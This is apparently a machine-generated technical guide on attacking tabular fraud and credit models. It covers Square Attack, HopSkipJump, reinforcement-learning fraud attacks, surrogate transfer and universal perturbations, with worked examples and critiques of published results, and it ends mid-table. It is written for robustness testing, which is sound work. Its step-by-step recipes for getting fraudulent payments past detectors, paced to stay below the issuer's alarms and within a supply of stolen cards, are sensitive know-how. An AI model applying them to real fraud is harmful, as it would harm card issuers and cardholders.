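In a query-based attack, the attacker changes a record, submits it to the model and uses the output to choose the next change. The attack needs no gradient, so it works on boosted trees, whose scores are constant between splits. It also suits an outsider, who sees only a live system's outputs.

Score-based attacks use the model's numerical output, while decision-based attacks use only the final answer, such as "approved" or "declined". An invented fraud detector illustrates the difference. It adds the outputs of three small trees to a constant of −1.5 and converts the sum to a risk with σ.

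| Tree | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| Is the amount above $180? | +1.0 | −0.5 |
| Is the time before 6 a.m.? | +0.8 | −0.3 |
| Is the shop more than 50 km from the cardholder's home? | +0.6 | −0.2 |

A fraudulent payment of $200 at 5 a.m., 80 km from home, has a sum of 0.9 and a risk of 0.711. Lowering the amount to $180 cuts the risk to 0.354. The issuer declines both payments because it blocks anything above 0.20. Only an attacker who sees the scores can tell that lowering the amount helped.

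Small trial changes can be useless even when the attacker can see scores. ZOO (zeroth-order optimisation), an early score-based attack, uses such changes to estimate the gradient. Here a change of $1 leaves the risk at 0.711, so the estimate is zero. ZOO can work on trees if its trial changes are large enough to cross a split, and it was one of the three algorithms that Cartella and colleagues used successfully.

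### One round of Square Attack

*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) is a score-based attack that uses random search instead of estimating a gradient. It proposes a random change and keeps it only if the score improves, using one query per proposal. On images, each proposal alters a square patch, because image networks detect patterns among neighbouring pixels. Columns in a payment record have no spatial layout, so a version for tables can pick columns at random.

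Under an L∞ budget, the attack starts by moving every feature to its upper or lower limit, since successful perturbations usually use the whole budget. For example, if the fraudster can change the amount by up to $30, the time by up to two hours and the distance by up to 10 km, the attack starts by changing all three by the maximum. Each proposal then moves a random group of features to one of their limits.

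| Query | Payment | Risk | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $230, 3 a.m., 90 km | 0.711 | Starting point |
| 2 | $170, 3 a.m., 90 km | 0.354 | Keep the change |
| 3 | $170, 3 a.m., 70 km | 0.354 | Undo the change |
| 4 | $170, 7 a.m., 90 km | 0.154 | Payment accepted, so stop |

In a run of 10,000 queries, the published schedule halves the group size eight times, at queries 10, 50, 200, 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000. A search that began by altering half of the 537 encoded columns in IEEE-CIS would end by altering one at a time.

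The threshold setting needs checking because the published attack, like the library attacks that Cartella and colleagues first ran, assumes a threshold of 0.5 for two classes. In the example, it would stop at query 2, with a payment that the issuer still blocks. The attack also discards changes that leave the score the same, and on tree models many do. Keeping some of them can help when a tree responds only to two changes made together.

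On ImageNet, a large photo dataset, Square Attack needed 1.8 to 3 times fewer queries than the best earlier attack of its kind. It also beat some white-box attacks on standard benchmarks.

### One round of HopSkipJump

*HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) requires only the model's decisions. It starts from a record that already gets the decision the attacker wants, then moves that record as close as possible to the original while keeping that decision.

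The two-feature credit scorer, p = σ(x₁ − 2x₂ − 2), can illustrate one round. The applicant has a loan amount of 0.5 and an income of −0.2, and the lender refuses any applicant who scores above 0.20.

1. Start with an application that the lender approves, such as (−0.3, −0.2), which asks for a much smaller loan. Search between it and the original by repeated halving. The lender approves a loan of 0.1, refuses 0.3 and approves 0.2. The point (0.2, −0.2) is therefore just inside the approved region, at a distance of 0.30 from the original.
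2. Submit 100 slightly altered copies of that application. Average the changes that the lender approved and subtract the average of those it refused. The result points, approximately, towards a smaller loan and a higher income, in the ratio 1 to 2.
3. Move in that direction by the current distance divided by √t, where t is the number of the round. In round one the move is 0.30, which leads to (0.07, 0.07). If the lender refused this application, the attack would halve the move and try again.
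4. Search back towards the original. This ends near (0.37, −0.12), at a distance of 0.15. The smallest change that could work is 0.128.

Step 2 uses most of the queries. The number of copies grows with √t, and five rounds use about 840. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the typical L2 distance for one network was 0.56 after 1,000 queries, 0.21 after 5,000 and 0.13 after 20,000. For the older Boundary Attack, which moves at random and discards failures, the distance was 2.78 after 1,000 queries. *TabAttackBench* reports the same trade-off for tables: black-box attacks that use fewer queries tend to make larger, more visible changes.

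Chen and colleagues' proof that their method works assumes smooth scores, so it does not cover trees. A tree ensemble's boundary is made of flat sections, each at a split in one field. Copies made near one section usually reveal only that field, so the attack may need many rounds to find that changing two fields together would require a smaller total change.

### Exact answers for tree ensembles

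A tester with access to the trees can often find the smallest change exactly. The splits divide all possible records into boxes, and the score is constant inside each box. The three-tree detector has eight boxes, three of which have a risk below 0.20. To reach the nearest of these within the fraudster's limits, the $200 payment must be $20 smaller and made one hour later. Square Attack found a larger change because it pushes every feature to its limit.

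Real ensembles have too many boxes to list. An exact solver represents each split with a 0-or-1 variable, adds equations that tie the splits to the leaves, and uses integer programming to rule out most combinations without trying them. Rules such as "open accounts cannot outnumber total accounts" can be added directly, but the instalment formula is harder to add because it is not linear.

If the solver finishes, it proves that no smaller change works, which none of the searches described so far can do. Solving time can grow exponentially with the size of the ensemble. A solver that runs out of time can still report a distance below which no attack exists, and the tester can compare that distance with the size of the smallest successful change a query-based attack has found.

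### FraudBench's two rankings

In FraudBench, Zeng and colleagues ran Square Attack with ε = 0.1 on a neural network, an XGBoost model and an ensemble that averages the predictions of those two models and a logistic regression. The table gives the PR-AUC under the unconstrained attack, the PR-AUC after the researchers filtered out infeasible records, and the share of attacked records that were feasible.

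| Dataset | Model | Unconstrained | Filtered | Feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE-CIS | Neural network | 0.109 | 0.432 | 21.8% |
| IEEE-CIS | XGBoost | 0.037 | 0.548 | 3.2% |
| IEEE-CIS | Ensemble | 0.063 | 0.516 | 12.5% |
| Lending Club | Neural network | 0.121 | 0.305 | 38.9% |
| Lending Club | XGBoost | 0.179 | 0.360 | 24.3% |
| Lending Club | Ensemble | 0.139 | 0.367 | 38.0% |
| Sparkov | Neural network | 0.003 | 0.625 | 44.0% |
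| Sparkov | XGBoost | 0.109 | 0.678 | 19.5% |
| Sparkov | Ensemble | 0.074 | 0.507 | 1.4% |
| CCFD | Neural network | 0.651 | 0.651 | 100% |
| CCFD | XGBoost | 0.774 | 0.774 | 100% |
| CCFD | Ensemble | 0.728 | 0.728 | 100% |

On IEEE-CIS, filtering reverses the order of the models. The neural network moves from first under the unconstrained attack to last after filtering, and XGBoost moves from last to first.

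Neither order shows which model is safer. The unconstrained figure for XGBoost, 0.037, is about what a random ranking would score, since 3.5% of the payments are fraudulent, but almost 97% of the records used to compute it break a rule. The filtered figures have the same flaw as in the CAPGD runs. They stay close to the PR-AUC before the attack (0.432 against 0.433 for the neural network), so they seem to reflect mainly how well each model works without an attack.

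FraudBench did not run Square Attack with the rules built into the search. Building them in is simple because the search needs no gradient, so the program can swap a whole category at once and recompute the instalment before each query.

Square Attack can also miss weaknesses in tree models. On CCFD, XGBoost's PR-AUC was 0.774 under Square Attack but 0.002 in a partial test with HopSkipJump. HopSkipJump has no fixed perturbation budget, so it may have changed the payments more. The two attacks gave similar results for XGBoost on IEEE-CIS and Lending Club, although the HopSkipJump figures come from only two random seeds on IEEE-CIS and one on Lending Club.

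In a master's project, *Adversarial Machine Learning for Robust Fraud Detection in Financial Systems*, Kapdi (2026) ran ten attacks, including boundary-based and query-based methods, on five models trained on IEEE-CIS. The models, which included XGBoost and a random forest, collapsed in performance.

### Attacking fewer features

HopSkipJump needs more queries when a record has more columns. For a smooth boundary, d columns and B altered copies, the match between the estimated direction and the true one is roughly

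√(2B / (2B + π(d − 1)))

where 1 is a perfect match. With 100 copies, the match is about 0.33 for the 537 columns of IEEE-CIS and 0.83 for 30 columns. The number of copies needed for a given match grows almost in proportion to the number of columns.

Pandey, Chaudhary and colleagues (2023), in *Improving the Robustness of Financial Models*, looked for a small set of features that could fool a fraud model. According to the 2026 survey by Zeng and colleagues, they trained a generative network to choose the set. The chosen features were mostly of middling importance, which affect the decision but attract less scrutiny than the most important ones. They used the IEEE-CIS data and the European card payments that FraudBench calls CCFD. Restricting Boundary Attack and HopSkipJump to the chosen features cut queries by about 75% and halved the time per attack, compared with attacking all the features.

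These figures are provisional because the same survey misdescribes the work of Gallagher and colleagues. The selector also needs training before the attack, and a fair comparison would include the data and queries that training uses. A tester can get part of the saving without training by applying the mutability mask before the search, so that the search uses no queries on fields the attacker can't change.

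### When every query is a fraud

Square Attack and HopSkipJump start again for each record, so the hundredth payment takes as many queries as the first. Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues (2025) argue in *FRAUD-RLA* that this makes such attacks a poor fit for card fraud. Each query to the live system is an attempted fraud, so a fraudster can't practise on it. Fraudsters also have a limited supply of cards, and they have to balance trying new patterns against reusing ones that work.

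FRAUD-RLA uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. For each card, a small neural network takes as input the fields the fraudster knows but can't change. It outputs an average value for each field the fraudster controls and how the values should vary around those averages. The program draws one payment from this distribution and submits it. The reward is 1 if the payment is accepted and 0 if it is blocked, and the program then adjusts the network to make rewarded choices more likely. The attack needs no training data and has no access to the card's payment history.

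The targets were a random forest and a neural network, each backed by a rule that blocked payments with extreme values. The baseline, mimicry, uses genuine payments to generate similar new ones. The table shows the best of several versions, some of which used only 1,000 genuine payments. Each success rate is the share of all payments up to that point that the detector accepted.

| Data and detector | Attacker controls | First 300 | First 1,000 | First 4,000 | Mimicry |
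|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, random forest | Every field | 15% | 37% | 75% | 86% |
| Synthetic, random forest | All except card and terminal histories | 24% | 25% | 28% | 26% |
| Synthetic, neural network | Every field | 72% | 86% | 89% | 90% |
| Synthetic, neural network | All except card and terminal histories | 80% | 93% | 97% | 33% |
| Real payments, random forest | A quarter of the fields | 46% | 57% | 64% | 34% |
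| Real payments, neural network | A quarter of the fields | 88% | 94% | 96% | 26% |

Hiding the histories protected the random forest but not the neural network. The random forest missed about 18% of the synthetic frauds before any attack, so the attack's 28% success rate is a small gain for 4,000 attempts. The neural network missed about 19% before the attack and 97% under it.

The averages don't show how slowly the attack can learn. In the top row, the detector blocked 255 of the first 300 payments. The success rate rose to about 46% over the next 700 and 88% over the last 3,000. If each card worked until its first refusal, a group with 500 cards would run out after about 750 attempts, around 260 of them successful. Mimicry, with a steady 86% success rate, would get more than 3,000 payments through with the same cards.

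Mimicry also did better on some artificial data where fraud and genuine payments were easy to separate. In one such test against a random forest, where the attacker controlled every field, mimicry always succeeded, while FRAUD-RLA succeeded 53% of the time.

The experiments favour the learner in other ways. It gets an immediate answer to every payment, the detector never changes, and it has no categories to choose from. The researchers also balanced the data so that half the payments were frauds. The real payments come from the anonymised CCFD data. The researchers assigned its columns to the attacker at random, so controlling a quarter of the fields does not correspond to anything a fraudster could do. Lunghi and colleagues say their method is not ready for use against a real system.

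### Setting the number of queries

A realistic test needs separate limits on queries and rounds. A round is one cycle of submitting records, receiving the answers and choosing what to send next.

queries = the smaller of (cards × attempts per card) and (attempts per day × days between retrainings)

rounds = days between retrainings / days until an answer arrives

In the invented card issuer example from the access statement, a group with 500 cards and two attempts per card can make 1,000 attempts. If the group can make only 40 attempts a day without triggering the issuer's alarms, and the issuer retrains its model every 14 days, the limit falls to 560. That is fewer than four rounds of HopSkipJump on a single payment. Roughly half the altered copies fall on the refused side of the boundary, so a batch of 100 would also use up about 50 cards if the issuer blocked each card after one refusal.

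Slow responses limit some attacks more than others. If a lender takes two days to decide and retrains its model every 90 days, an attacker gets 45 rounds of queries before the model changes. Square Attack needs the answer to one query before it can choose the next, so it can make only 45 queries. HopSkipJump can send a batch of altered copies in one round, but it needs further rounds for its binary searches.

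The tester can then build these limits into the attack:

1. Retire a card when the real system would block it. Give the next card its own payment history, because an answer about one card may not hold for another.
2. Delay each answer by as long as the real one takes.
3. Retrain the detector on schedule, using the frauds that the firm would have discovered by then, and let the attack continue against the new version.
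4. Count repeated attempts that the firm's monitoring would notice. Chen and colleagues point out that a system can flag many similar queries in a short time.
5. Record success after several numbers of queries, such as 50, 200 and 560, to show how much a tighter limit would help.

Every success rate also needs a stated denominator. If HopSkipJump gets one chosen payment accepted after 839 trial submissions, its success rate is 100% per target record. FRAUD-RLA's rates count every submission, including the failures it learns from, so they are not comparable with that figure.

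If an attacker has a private copy of the model, only the finished payments count against the 560, so the tester should run the search on the copy until it succeeds on no further records.

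## Running a transfer attack from a surrogate model

Querying a live system uses up an attacker's cards, loan applications or time. A transfer attack avoids most of this because the attacker searches on the surrogate instead. In the strictest version, which *Defense That Attacks* (2025) applies to image classifiers, the attacker sends the target no queries while preparing the attack.

### The procedure

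1. Collect data similar to the target's training data. This is hard for a card fraudster, because a random sample of payments contains very little fraud, as Lunghi and colleagues point out. The tester should use only data that the attacker in the access statement could obtain.
2. Label the records. Known outcomes, such as past defaults, need no queries. An attacker who can query the target may use its decisions as labels instead, so that the surrogate learns to copy them.
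3. Train the surrogate and check it on new records. If it can't tell good cases from bad, its gradients are unlikely to help.
4. Attack the surrogate under the usual mask, constraints and budget. Continue after its decision flips, until the budget runs out.
5. Submit the altered records to the target and count the wrong decisions.
6. Do the same with random changes of equal size that obey the same rules.

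A surrogate trained on the target's labels can be very effective. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, trained logistic regressions on the answers to 800 queries. Classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google then misclassified 96.2% and 88.9% of the altered inputs. However, 800 queries is more than the 560 attempts that the invented card issuer allows.

For step 6 under an L∞ budget, the tester can keep the size of each change and choose its sign at random. If the transferred records fool the target 40% of the time and the random ones 25%, the surrogate accounts for only 15 percentage points. The tester can also give each record the perturbation computed for a different record. If that works equally well, the same change works on most records, and the attacker doesn't need to compute a new one each time.

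### Why attacks transfer

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, start from the same straight-line estimate of the loss that leads to FGSM. If the attacker takes a small step of L2 length ε along the surrogate's gradient, the target's loss rises by about

ε × ‖∇ₓJ‖ × cos φ

where ∇ₓJ is the gradient of the target's loss and φ is the angle between the two models' gradients. In a white-box attack the angle is zero and the cosine is 1. The cosine is therefore the fraction of the white-box damage that survives the transfer.

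The invented credit model refuses an applicant with a logit of 0.62. Its weights for income, loan amount and months employed are −0.9, 0.7 and −0.5. The table shows how far the applicant's features must move along each surrogate's gradient before the target approves the application.

| Surrogate's weights | Cosine | L2 length needed |
|---|---|---|
| −0.9, 0.7, −0.5 (same as the target) | 1.00 | 0.498 |
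| −0.6, 0.9, −0.2 | 0.93 | 0.537 |
| −0.2, 0.1, −1.0 | 0.59 | 0.847 |

The surrogate in the bottom row relies mostly on months employed, the input that affects the target's output least, so the applicant wastes much of the change on it.

An attack can also fail to transfer if it stops as soon as it fools the surrogate. Suppose the surrogate in the middle row gives this applicant a logit of 0.50. A change of 0.455 fools the surrogate but lowers the target's logit only to 0.10, so the lender still refuses the applicant. Demontis and colleagues therefore push each example as far past the surrogate's boundary as the budget allows.

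The researchers identify two other influences on transfer. A target with large gradients is easier to fool, whichever surrogate the attacker uses. Attacks transfer less well from a surrogate whose loss changes a lot when it is retrained on a fresh sample, because they may target a maximum that the target model's loss doesn't have. Simpler surrogates have smoother losses, and attacks from them typically transferred better than attacks from complex surrogates of the same type. In one experiment on handwritten digits, the researchers trained the target on 5,900 images and the surrogate on a different 5,900, with no queries.

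Gradients align because models trained for the same task tend to learn the same predictive features. Two lenders' models will probably both treat low income as a sign of risk, so overstating income helps against both. Each model also learns its own quirks. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) describes a surrogate's gradient as a mixture of shared and model-specific parts, of which only the shared part transfers. For images, the model-specific part lies mostly in fine detail, which can be filtered out. Loan files have no equivalent, but attacking several surrogates at once can help because their quirks partly cancel. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) recommends this when the attacker can't query the target.

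*The Scissors Effect* (2026) tested whether alignment at the unaltered image predicted whether the attack on that image would transfer, and found that it did not in any of eight pairs of image models. The study also measured alignment at every step of the attack, with and without random resizing of the image. Whenever resizing raised or lowered a pair's average alignment, the success rate changed in the same direction. A tester who wants to use the cosine should therefore measure it along the whole path of the attack.

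Two results from 2025 on robust surrogates seem to conflict, but they could both hold because one compares defended models with ordinary ones and the other compares defended models with each other. *Defense That Attacks* found that adversarially trained image models made better surrogates than ordinary ones, apparently because they rely on more general features. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* found no clear link between a model's robustness and how well its attacks transferred among ten defended models ranging from weak to strong. The correlations lay between −0.5 and 0.5, and with ten models even 0.5 could easily be chance.

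### Changing the type of model

A surrogate can be a different type of model from the target. On handwritten digits, Papernot and colleagues found that a decision tree misclassified 87.4% of the adversarial examples they had made using a logistic regression model. Neural networks were the hardest to fool this way, misclassifying at most 38.3% of the examples made using any other type of model.

*On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* includes a similar test on Lending Club data. The researchers ran CAA, the constrained attack that combines gradients with an evolutionary search, on one model and submitted the altered loans to the others. The table shows the share of bad loans that three of the targets still recognised as bad.

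| Surrogate | Random forest | XGBoost | STG |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (unaltered loans) | 64.6% | 67.9% | 66.0% |
| VIME | 6.5% | 10.2% | 62.1% |
| RLN | 7.8% | 11.8% | 63.7% |
| TabTransformer | 21.3% | 29.1% | 59.8% |
| TabNet | 28.1% | 24.2% | 65.1% |
| XGBoost | 39.2% | 10.3% (direct) | 63.8% |
| Random forest | 27.5% (direct) | 42.1% | 63.8% |
| STG | 55.4% | 58.5% | 52.6% (direct) |

A tester who used only STG as a surrogate would have concluded that the random forest was fairly safe, but with VIME as the surrogate, the forest recognised only one bad loan in fifteen. STG probably did badly because CAA rarely succeeded against it, which left few damaging loans to use against the random forest.

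The forest's results also show that a direct attack can miss weaknesses. CAA can't use gradients on a forest, so it relies on its search, and the forest still recognised 27.5% of bad loans. Loans altered to fool VIME or RLN reduced that share much further, although the attacker never queried the forest.

### How much shared data matters

All the models in that table learned from the same dataset, which favours the attacker. The researchers tested the effect of shared data on TabPFNv2 and TabICL, two of the pretrained models that rely on labelled examples supplied with each record. The surrogate and the target were the same model and differed only in those examples. The table below again gives the share of bad loans that the target recognised.

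| Examples given to the surrogate | TabPFNv2 | TabICL |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 59.6% | 59.6% |
| A tenth of the target's examples | 46.0% | 43.4% |
| 10,000 examples from the same training set | 32.6% | 27.9% |
| Exactly the target's examples | 9.2% | 10.1% |

A large fresh sample helped the attacker more than a small part of the target's own data. According to the paper's text, the fresh sample beat the exact examples on Lending Club, but its table shows the opposite. Results varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of up to 12 percentage points. The attacker also had the advantage of knowing the exact pretrained model.

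Shared data doesn't always matter this much. After attacks from the same three surrogates on hospital data, TabPFNv2 recognised 36.9%, 35.4% and 30.8% of the positive cases. In the bank experiment by Carminati and colleagues, a surrogate trained on the bank's own data did no better than one trained on older payments. A tester can measure the effect by training surrogates on different amounts of shared data and comparing the results.

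### Adding purchases to a customer's history

In *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Models for Financial Transaction Records*, Fursov, Morozov and colleagues (2021) attacked models that read a customer's whole transaction history. Each entry has a merchant category code (such as "drugstore" or "cash machine"), an amount and a time. They used four datasets from three financial institutions. Two are used to predict which of four age groups a customer belongs to, one to predict whether a customer will leave, and one to predict whether a borrower will default. They trained the target models on 65% of each dataset and the surrogate models on the other 35%.

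An attacker can't add 0.1 to a merchant code, so some of the attacks work on embeddings, the lists of numbers that a network uses to represent the codes. The program picks a transaction at random, moves its embedding one FGSM step along the surrogate's gradient, and substitutes the code whose embedding is nearest to the new point. Suppose "grocery" is (0.2, 0.1), "drugstore" is (0.9, −0.6) and "cash machine" is (−0.3, 0.4). If the step leads from "grocery" to (0.7, −0.4), the nearest code is "drugstore", which replaces "grocery" in the transaction.

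Other attacks use a language model trained to fill in hidden transactions. The model generates many plausible versions of a transaction history, and the attacker keeps the one that most misleads the surrogate. A combined version uses gradients but accepts only codes that are plausible under a language model.

Each approach can replace old transactions or append new ones. Appending is more realistic, since customers can make more purchases but can't change past ones.

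The paper's best-known result, repeated in the survey by Zeng and colleagues, is that changing about two transactions fools a model with a probability of at least 0.8. Only one of the 23 combinations of attack and dataset in the main black-box results matches this claim. In that case, appending two purchases to customers' histories in one of the age datasets reduced accuracy from 0.66 to 0.12. Even here, the meaning of "fooled" is unclear, because the paper describes accuracy under attack as the share of customers still classified correctly, but its formula calculates the share of predictions that stay the same. If the description is right, about a third of those customers were already misclassified before the attack.

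The default dataset is the most relevant to a lender, and the attacks were less effective on it. Histories averaged 268 transactions. The appending attacks added six transactions, the language-model replacements changed about six, and the FGSM replacements changed between eight and fourteen. GRU and LSTM networks read a history in order, and a CNN is a convolutional network. The table shows accuracy under attack.

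| Attack | GRU target, GRU surrogate | LSTM target, CNN surrogate | CNN target, GRU surrogate | White-box attack on GRU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Replace, language model | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| Replace, FGSM | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.02 |
| Append, language model | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| Append, FGSM | 0.44 | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.14 |

Six purchases chosen by FGSM roughly halved the GRU's accuracy when the surrogate was also a GRU. The attack was weaker when the two models had different designs, but it still worked. The gradient attacks lost much of their power in transfer. This was clearest for the replacements, which left accuracy at 0.02 with full access but at 0.67 with a surrogate.

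These figures don't show how many defaulters would get a loan, because accuracy covers both defaulters and good borrowers. Some of the errors may be good borrowers whom the model now expects to default, which no borrower wants. The damage from six random purchases also wasn't measured, so the share of the damage due to the surrogate is unknown.

The experiments provide even less evidence about fraud, because none of the four datasets has fraud labels. The age results show that a few purchases can change what this kind of network predicts from a transaction history. A fraudster might similarly make small, ordinary purchases on a stolen card before a large one. But a fraud detector would score each of those purchases too, and any of them might get the card blocked. Testing this would require labelled frauds and a detector that responds after every payment.

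In one of the age datasets, limiting the value of a single appended purchase made no consistent difference to the result, so a cheap purchase may be enough for the attack. But the purchases that FGSM appended looked odd. Only 11% of them had a merchant code already in the customer's history, compared with 58% of those from the language model.

### "Foe for Fraud": from logistic regression to random forest

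In *Foe for Fraud*, Fok, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested transfer on CCFD, a labelled card-fraud dataset. They trained a logistic regression and a random forest on the same 80% of the payments, then ran FGSM against the logistic regression with ε = 2.2. The logistic regression's recall, the share of frauds it caught, fell from 0.92 to 0.56.

Thirty-six altered frauds got past the logistic regression, and 34 of them also got past the forest. The researchers define the transfer rate as the share of adversarial examples that the target misclassifies, which gives 34/36, or 94%. That share is taken only from the frauds that had already got past the surrogate. The test set contained about 100 frauds, so the attack got roughly a third of them past the forest. The paper reports the forest's recall as 0.95 before the attack but doesn't report it afterwards.

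Recall stopped falling once ε passed 2.2. In a logistic regression, a larger FGSM step always lowers the logit further, so every fraud should eventually get past the model. Fok and colleagues' suggestion that larger changes may push frauds too far from realistic data therefore can't explain the plateau. The software may have returned zero gradients for the frauds the model was most sure of, or capped the values. Either way, the recall of 0.56 probably overstates how well the model would withstand a properly run attack.

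The larger problem is feasibility. Apart from time and amount, the CCFD columns are 28 principal components, which are anonymised mixtures of the original fields. In the one altered fraud that the paper prints in full, the time changes by 2.2 seconds and the amount drops from 19.73 to 17.53, so the changes to the components almost certainly account for most of the attack's effect. Nobody outside the bank can tell whether any purchase would shift all 28 components by exactly 2.2, which purchase that would be, or whether a fraudster controls the underlying fields.

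The changes are also large. The standard deviation of the components falls from about 1.96 for the first to 0.33 for the last, so a change of 2.2 is about 1.1 standard deviations for the first and 6.7 for the last. On the same dataset, Zeng and colleagues' gradient attack on a neural network flipped no predictions with a budget of 0.1 standard deviations. Changes as large as those in "Foe for Fraud" might fool a forest even if their signs were random, and the experiment has no control with random signs to rule this out.

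"Foe for Fraud" therefore shows that examples made on a linear model can fool a forest trained on the same data. It doesn't show that a fraudster could make such payments, or that a surrogate trained on another bank's data would work as well.

### One perturbation for many records

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, showed that one perturbation can fool an image classifier on most images and still be too small for a person to notice easily. An attack can be universal, meaning that it works on many inputs, without transferring to other models, and it can transfer without being universal.

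For a linear model, a universal perturbation is easy to find because the gradient points the same way for every refused applicant. In the invented credit model, raising income and months employed by 0.3 and lowering the loan amount by 0.3 reduces every applicant's logit by 0.63, so any refused applicant whose logit was below 0.63 is approved. For the same reason, FGSM in "Foe for Fraud" must have added the same numbers to every fraud it changed, so the experiment tested both a universal perturbation and a transfer attack.

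In a curved model the best direction differs between records, so the attacker has to search for a compromise. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) describes the original method:

1. Start with a perturbation v of zero and a sample of records.
2. Add v to the next record. If the model still decides correctly, find the smallest extra change that fools it and add that to v.
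3. If v now exceeds the budget, shrink it to fit.
4. Go through the sample repeatedly until v fools the model on a large enough share of it.

The tester should then measure success on records that were not in the sample.

Perturbations limited to 4% of an image's norm fooled leading image classifiers about 80% of the time or more, according to *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018). Some also transferred to networks they weren't designed for. *A Tutorial on Adversarial Learning Attacks and Countermeasures* (2022) cites one that fooled each of five such networks at least 56% of the time.

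An attacker can prepare a universal perturbation once and reuse it without further calculation, so a fixed pattern of orders is an attractive way to attack a trading model. Loan applications are less suitable because the same change has to be feasible for every applicant. Adding 18 months of employment might be plausible for a 40-year-old but impossible for someone who left school last year. For categorical features, the perturbation has to set a specific value, such as changing the loan purpose to "home improvement".

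### When a transfer attack fails

If a transfer attack fails, the tester should first confirm that the altered records fooled the surrogate. If they did not, the experiment has tested very little about transfer. The tester should then check how often the surrogate and the target agree on unaltered records, since a surrogate that has learned a different rule is unlikely to have useful gradients. If the target is a neural network, the tester can also compute the cosine between the two models' gradients along the attack's path.

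Even a well-trained surrogate can fail where another would succeed, as STG and VIME did against the random forest. A tester should therefore try several types, including at least one simple model and one neural network, and vary the training data. The tester should report each surrogate's success rate and the share of records for which at least one surrogate's attack succeeded. The combined share is a worst case, because an outside attacker doesn't know which surrogate will work, and a fraudster with two attempts per card can't try all seven surrogates.

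If every surrogate fails but a direct attack succeeds, the model's protection depends on keeping its parameters and training data secret.

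## Choosing attacks by what they cost

A tester with a private copy of a model needs computing time and staff hours to run an attack. An attacker needs stolen cards, data and trading capital, and risks detection. These demands can differ enough to make the same algorithm practical for only one of them, so a test plan should estimate both.

| Attack | Access | Gradients per record | Queries to the target per record | Data needed | Cost of each further record | Perturbation |
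|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-step | White-box | 1 | None | The records to attack | 1 gradient | Moves every permitted field by the full budget |
| Optimisation-based, k steps from r starting points | White-box | Up to k × r | None | The records to attack | Up to k × r gradients | Fitted to the record |
| Query-based, using scores | Black-box | None | Up to about 10,000 | The records to attack | A new search | Fitted to the record |
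| Query-based, using decisions | Black-box | None | About 300 to 30,000 | Also a record that already gets the wanted decision | A new search | Fitted to the record, and smaller with more queries |
| Transfer | Grey-box or black-box | As above, on a surrogate | One, plus any used to label training data | Data like the target's training set | The same gradients and one submission | Fitted to the surrogate |
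| Universal | White-box, or a surrogate | None after a one-off search | One | A sample of typical records | No gradients | The same for every record |

### Gradients for a million records

The number of gradients an attack must compute is roughly the number of records times the number of steps times the number of starting points. The running times below assume a small network and a computer that computes 10,000 gradients a second, an invented figure.

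| Attack on 1 million records | Gradients | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Single step | 1 million | 100 seconds |
| Ten steps | 10 million | 17 minutes |
| Ten steps with five restarts | 50 million | 83 minutes |
| 200 steps | 200 million | 5.6 hours |
| Universal perturbation | 50,000, once | 5 seconds |

The last row uses the settings of Goldblum and colleagues, who built universal perturbations for their order-book models from 200 batches of 50 samples, with 5 gradient steps on each. Their attack on individual records takes up to 200 steps. At that maximum, the universal attack needs less computation once it is used on more than 250 records. Compared with a single-step attack, it needs less computation only after 50,000 records.

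These break-even points are rough. The 200-step attack stops as soon as the prediction is wrong and rarely uses all 200 steps. If it averaged 20 steps, the universal perturbation would break even after 2,500 records instead of 250. The comparison also counts every record attacked, whether or not the attack fooled the model. On Ford shares, the universal perturbations fooled the models on 9.5% to 40.5% of eligible inputs.

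The attack on individual records can't be run live, because it chooses the first order using a full minute of market data, including data from the end of that minute. For a trader, this would be a stronger reason than cost to choose a universal perturbation.

Few tests need a million attacked records. A fraud test only has to attack frauds that the model catches, and a million payments like those in IEEE-CIS would include about 35,000 frauds. Ten steps with five restarts would take at most 1.75 million gradients. Testing a random sample takes even less computation. With 1,000 attacked records, the 95% margin of error on a success rate is at most about 3 percentage points. Attacking a million would reduce it to 0.1 points but take a thousand times as much computation. That is worthwhile only if the tester is looking for rare weaknesses or needs a precise estimate of losses.

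### Running times on tree models

Attacking boosted trees requires repeated scoring instead of gradients. In FraudBench, Zeng and colleagues recorded Square Attack times on IEEE-CIS of 29.5 for the neural network, 623.4 for XGBoost and 783.2 for the ensemble. The paper labels the column "Time" and gives no unit. If the figures are in seconds, the XGBoost run took about ten minutes, and if they are in minutes, it took more than ten hours. Whatever the unit, XGBoost took about 21 times as long as the neural network, and the ensemble about 27 times as long.

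That ratio doesn't apply to every tree model. Attacking XGBoost took only 4 times as long as attacking the neural network on CCFD, and 7 times as long on Sparkov. On Lending Club, the attack finished sooner on the ensemble than on XGBoost alone (477.7 against 540.3), although the ensemble contains an XGBoost model. The attack flipped about ten times as many of the ensemble's predictions, and a search that stops when it succeeds finishes sooner on an easy target. A long running time can therefore mean that the model is robust, slow or both.

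Computing cost is also why FraudBench used only a tenth of each dataset and ran HopSkipJump on only part of the benchmark.

Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026) report attack times in seconds in *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*. They trained CatBoost, another boosted-tree model, to detect network intrusions from four fields. They then attacked 1,000 records with three general black-box attacks and with A2PM, a method for tables that changes numbers and categories within patterns set by the tester. The third column extrapolates their times to a million records.

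| Attack | Time for 1,000 records | Time for 1 million | Predictions changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2PM | 0.17 seconds | 3 minutes | 89.2% |
| ZOO | 2.24 seconds | 37 minutes | 0% |
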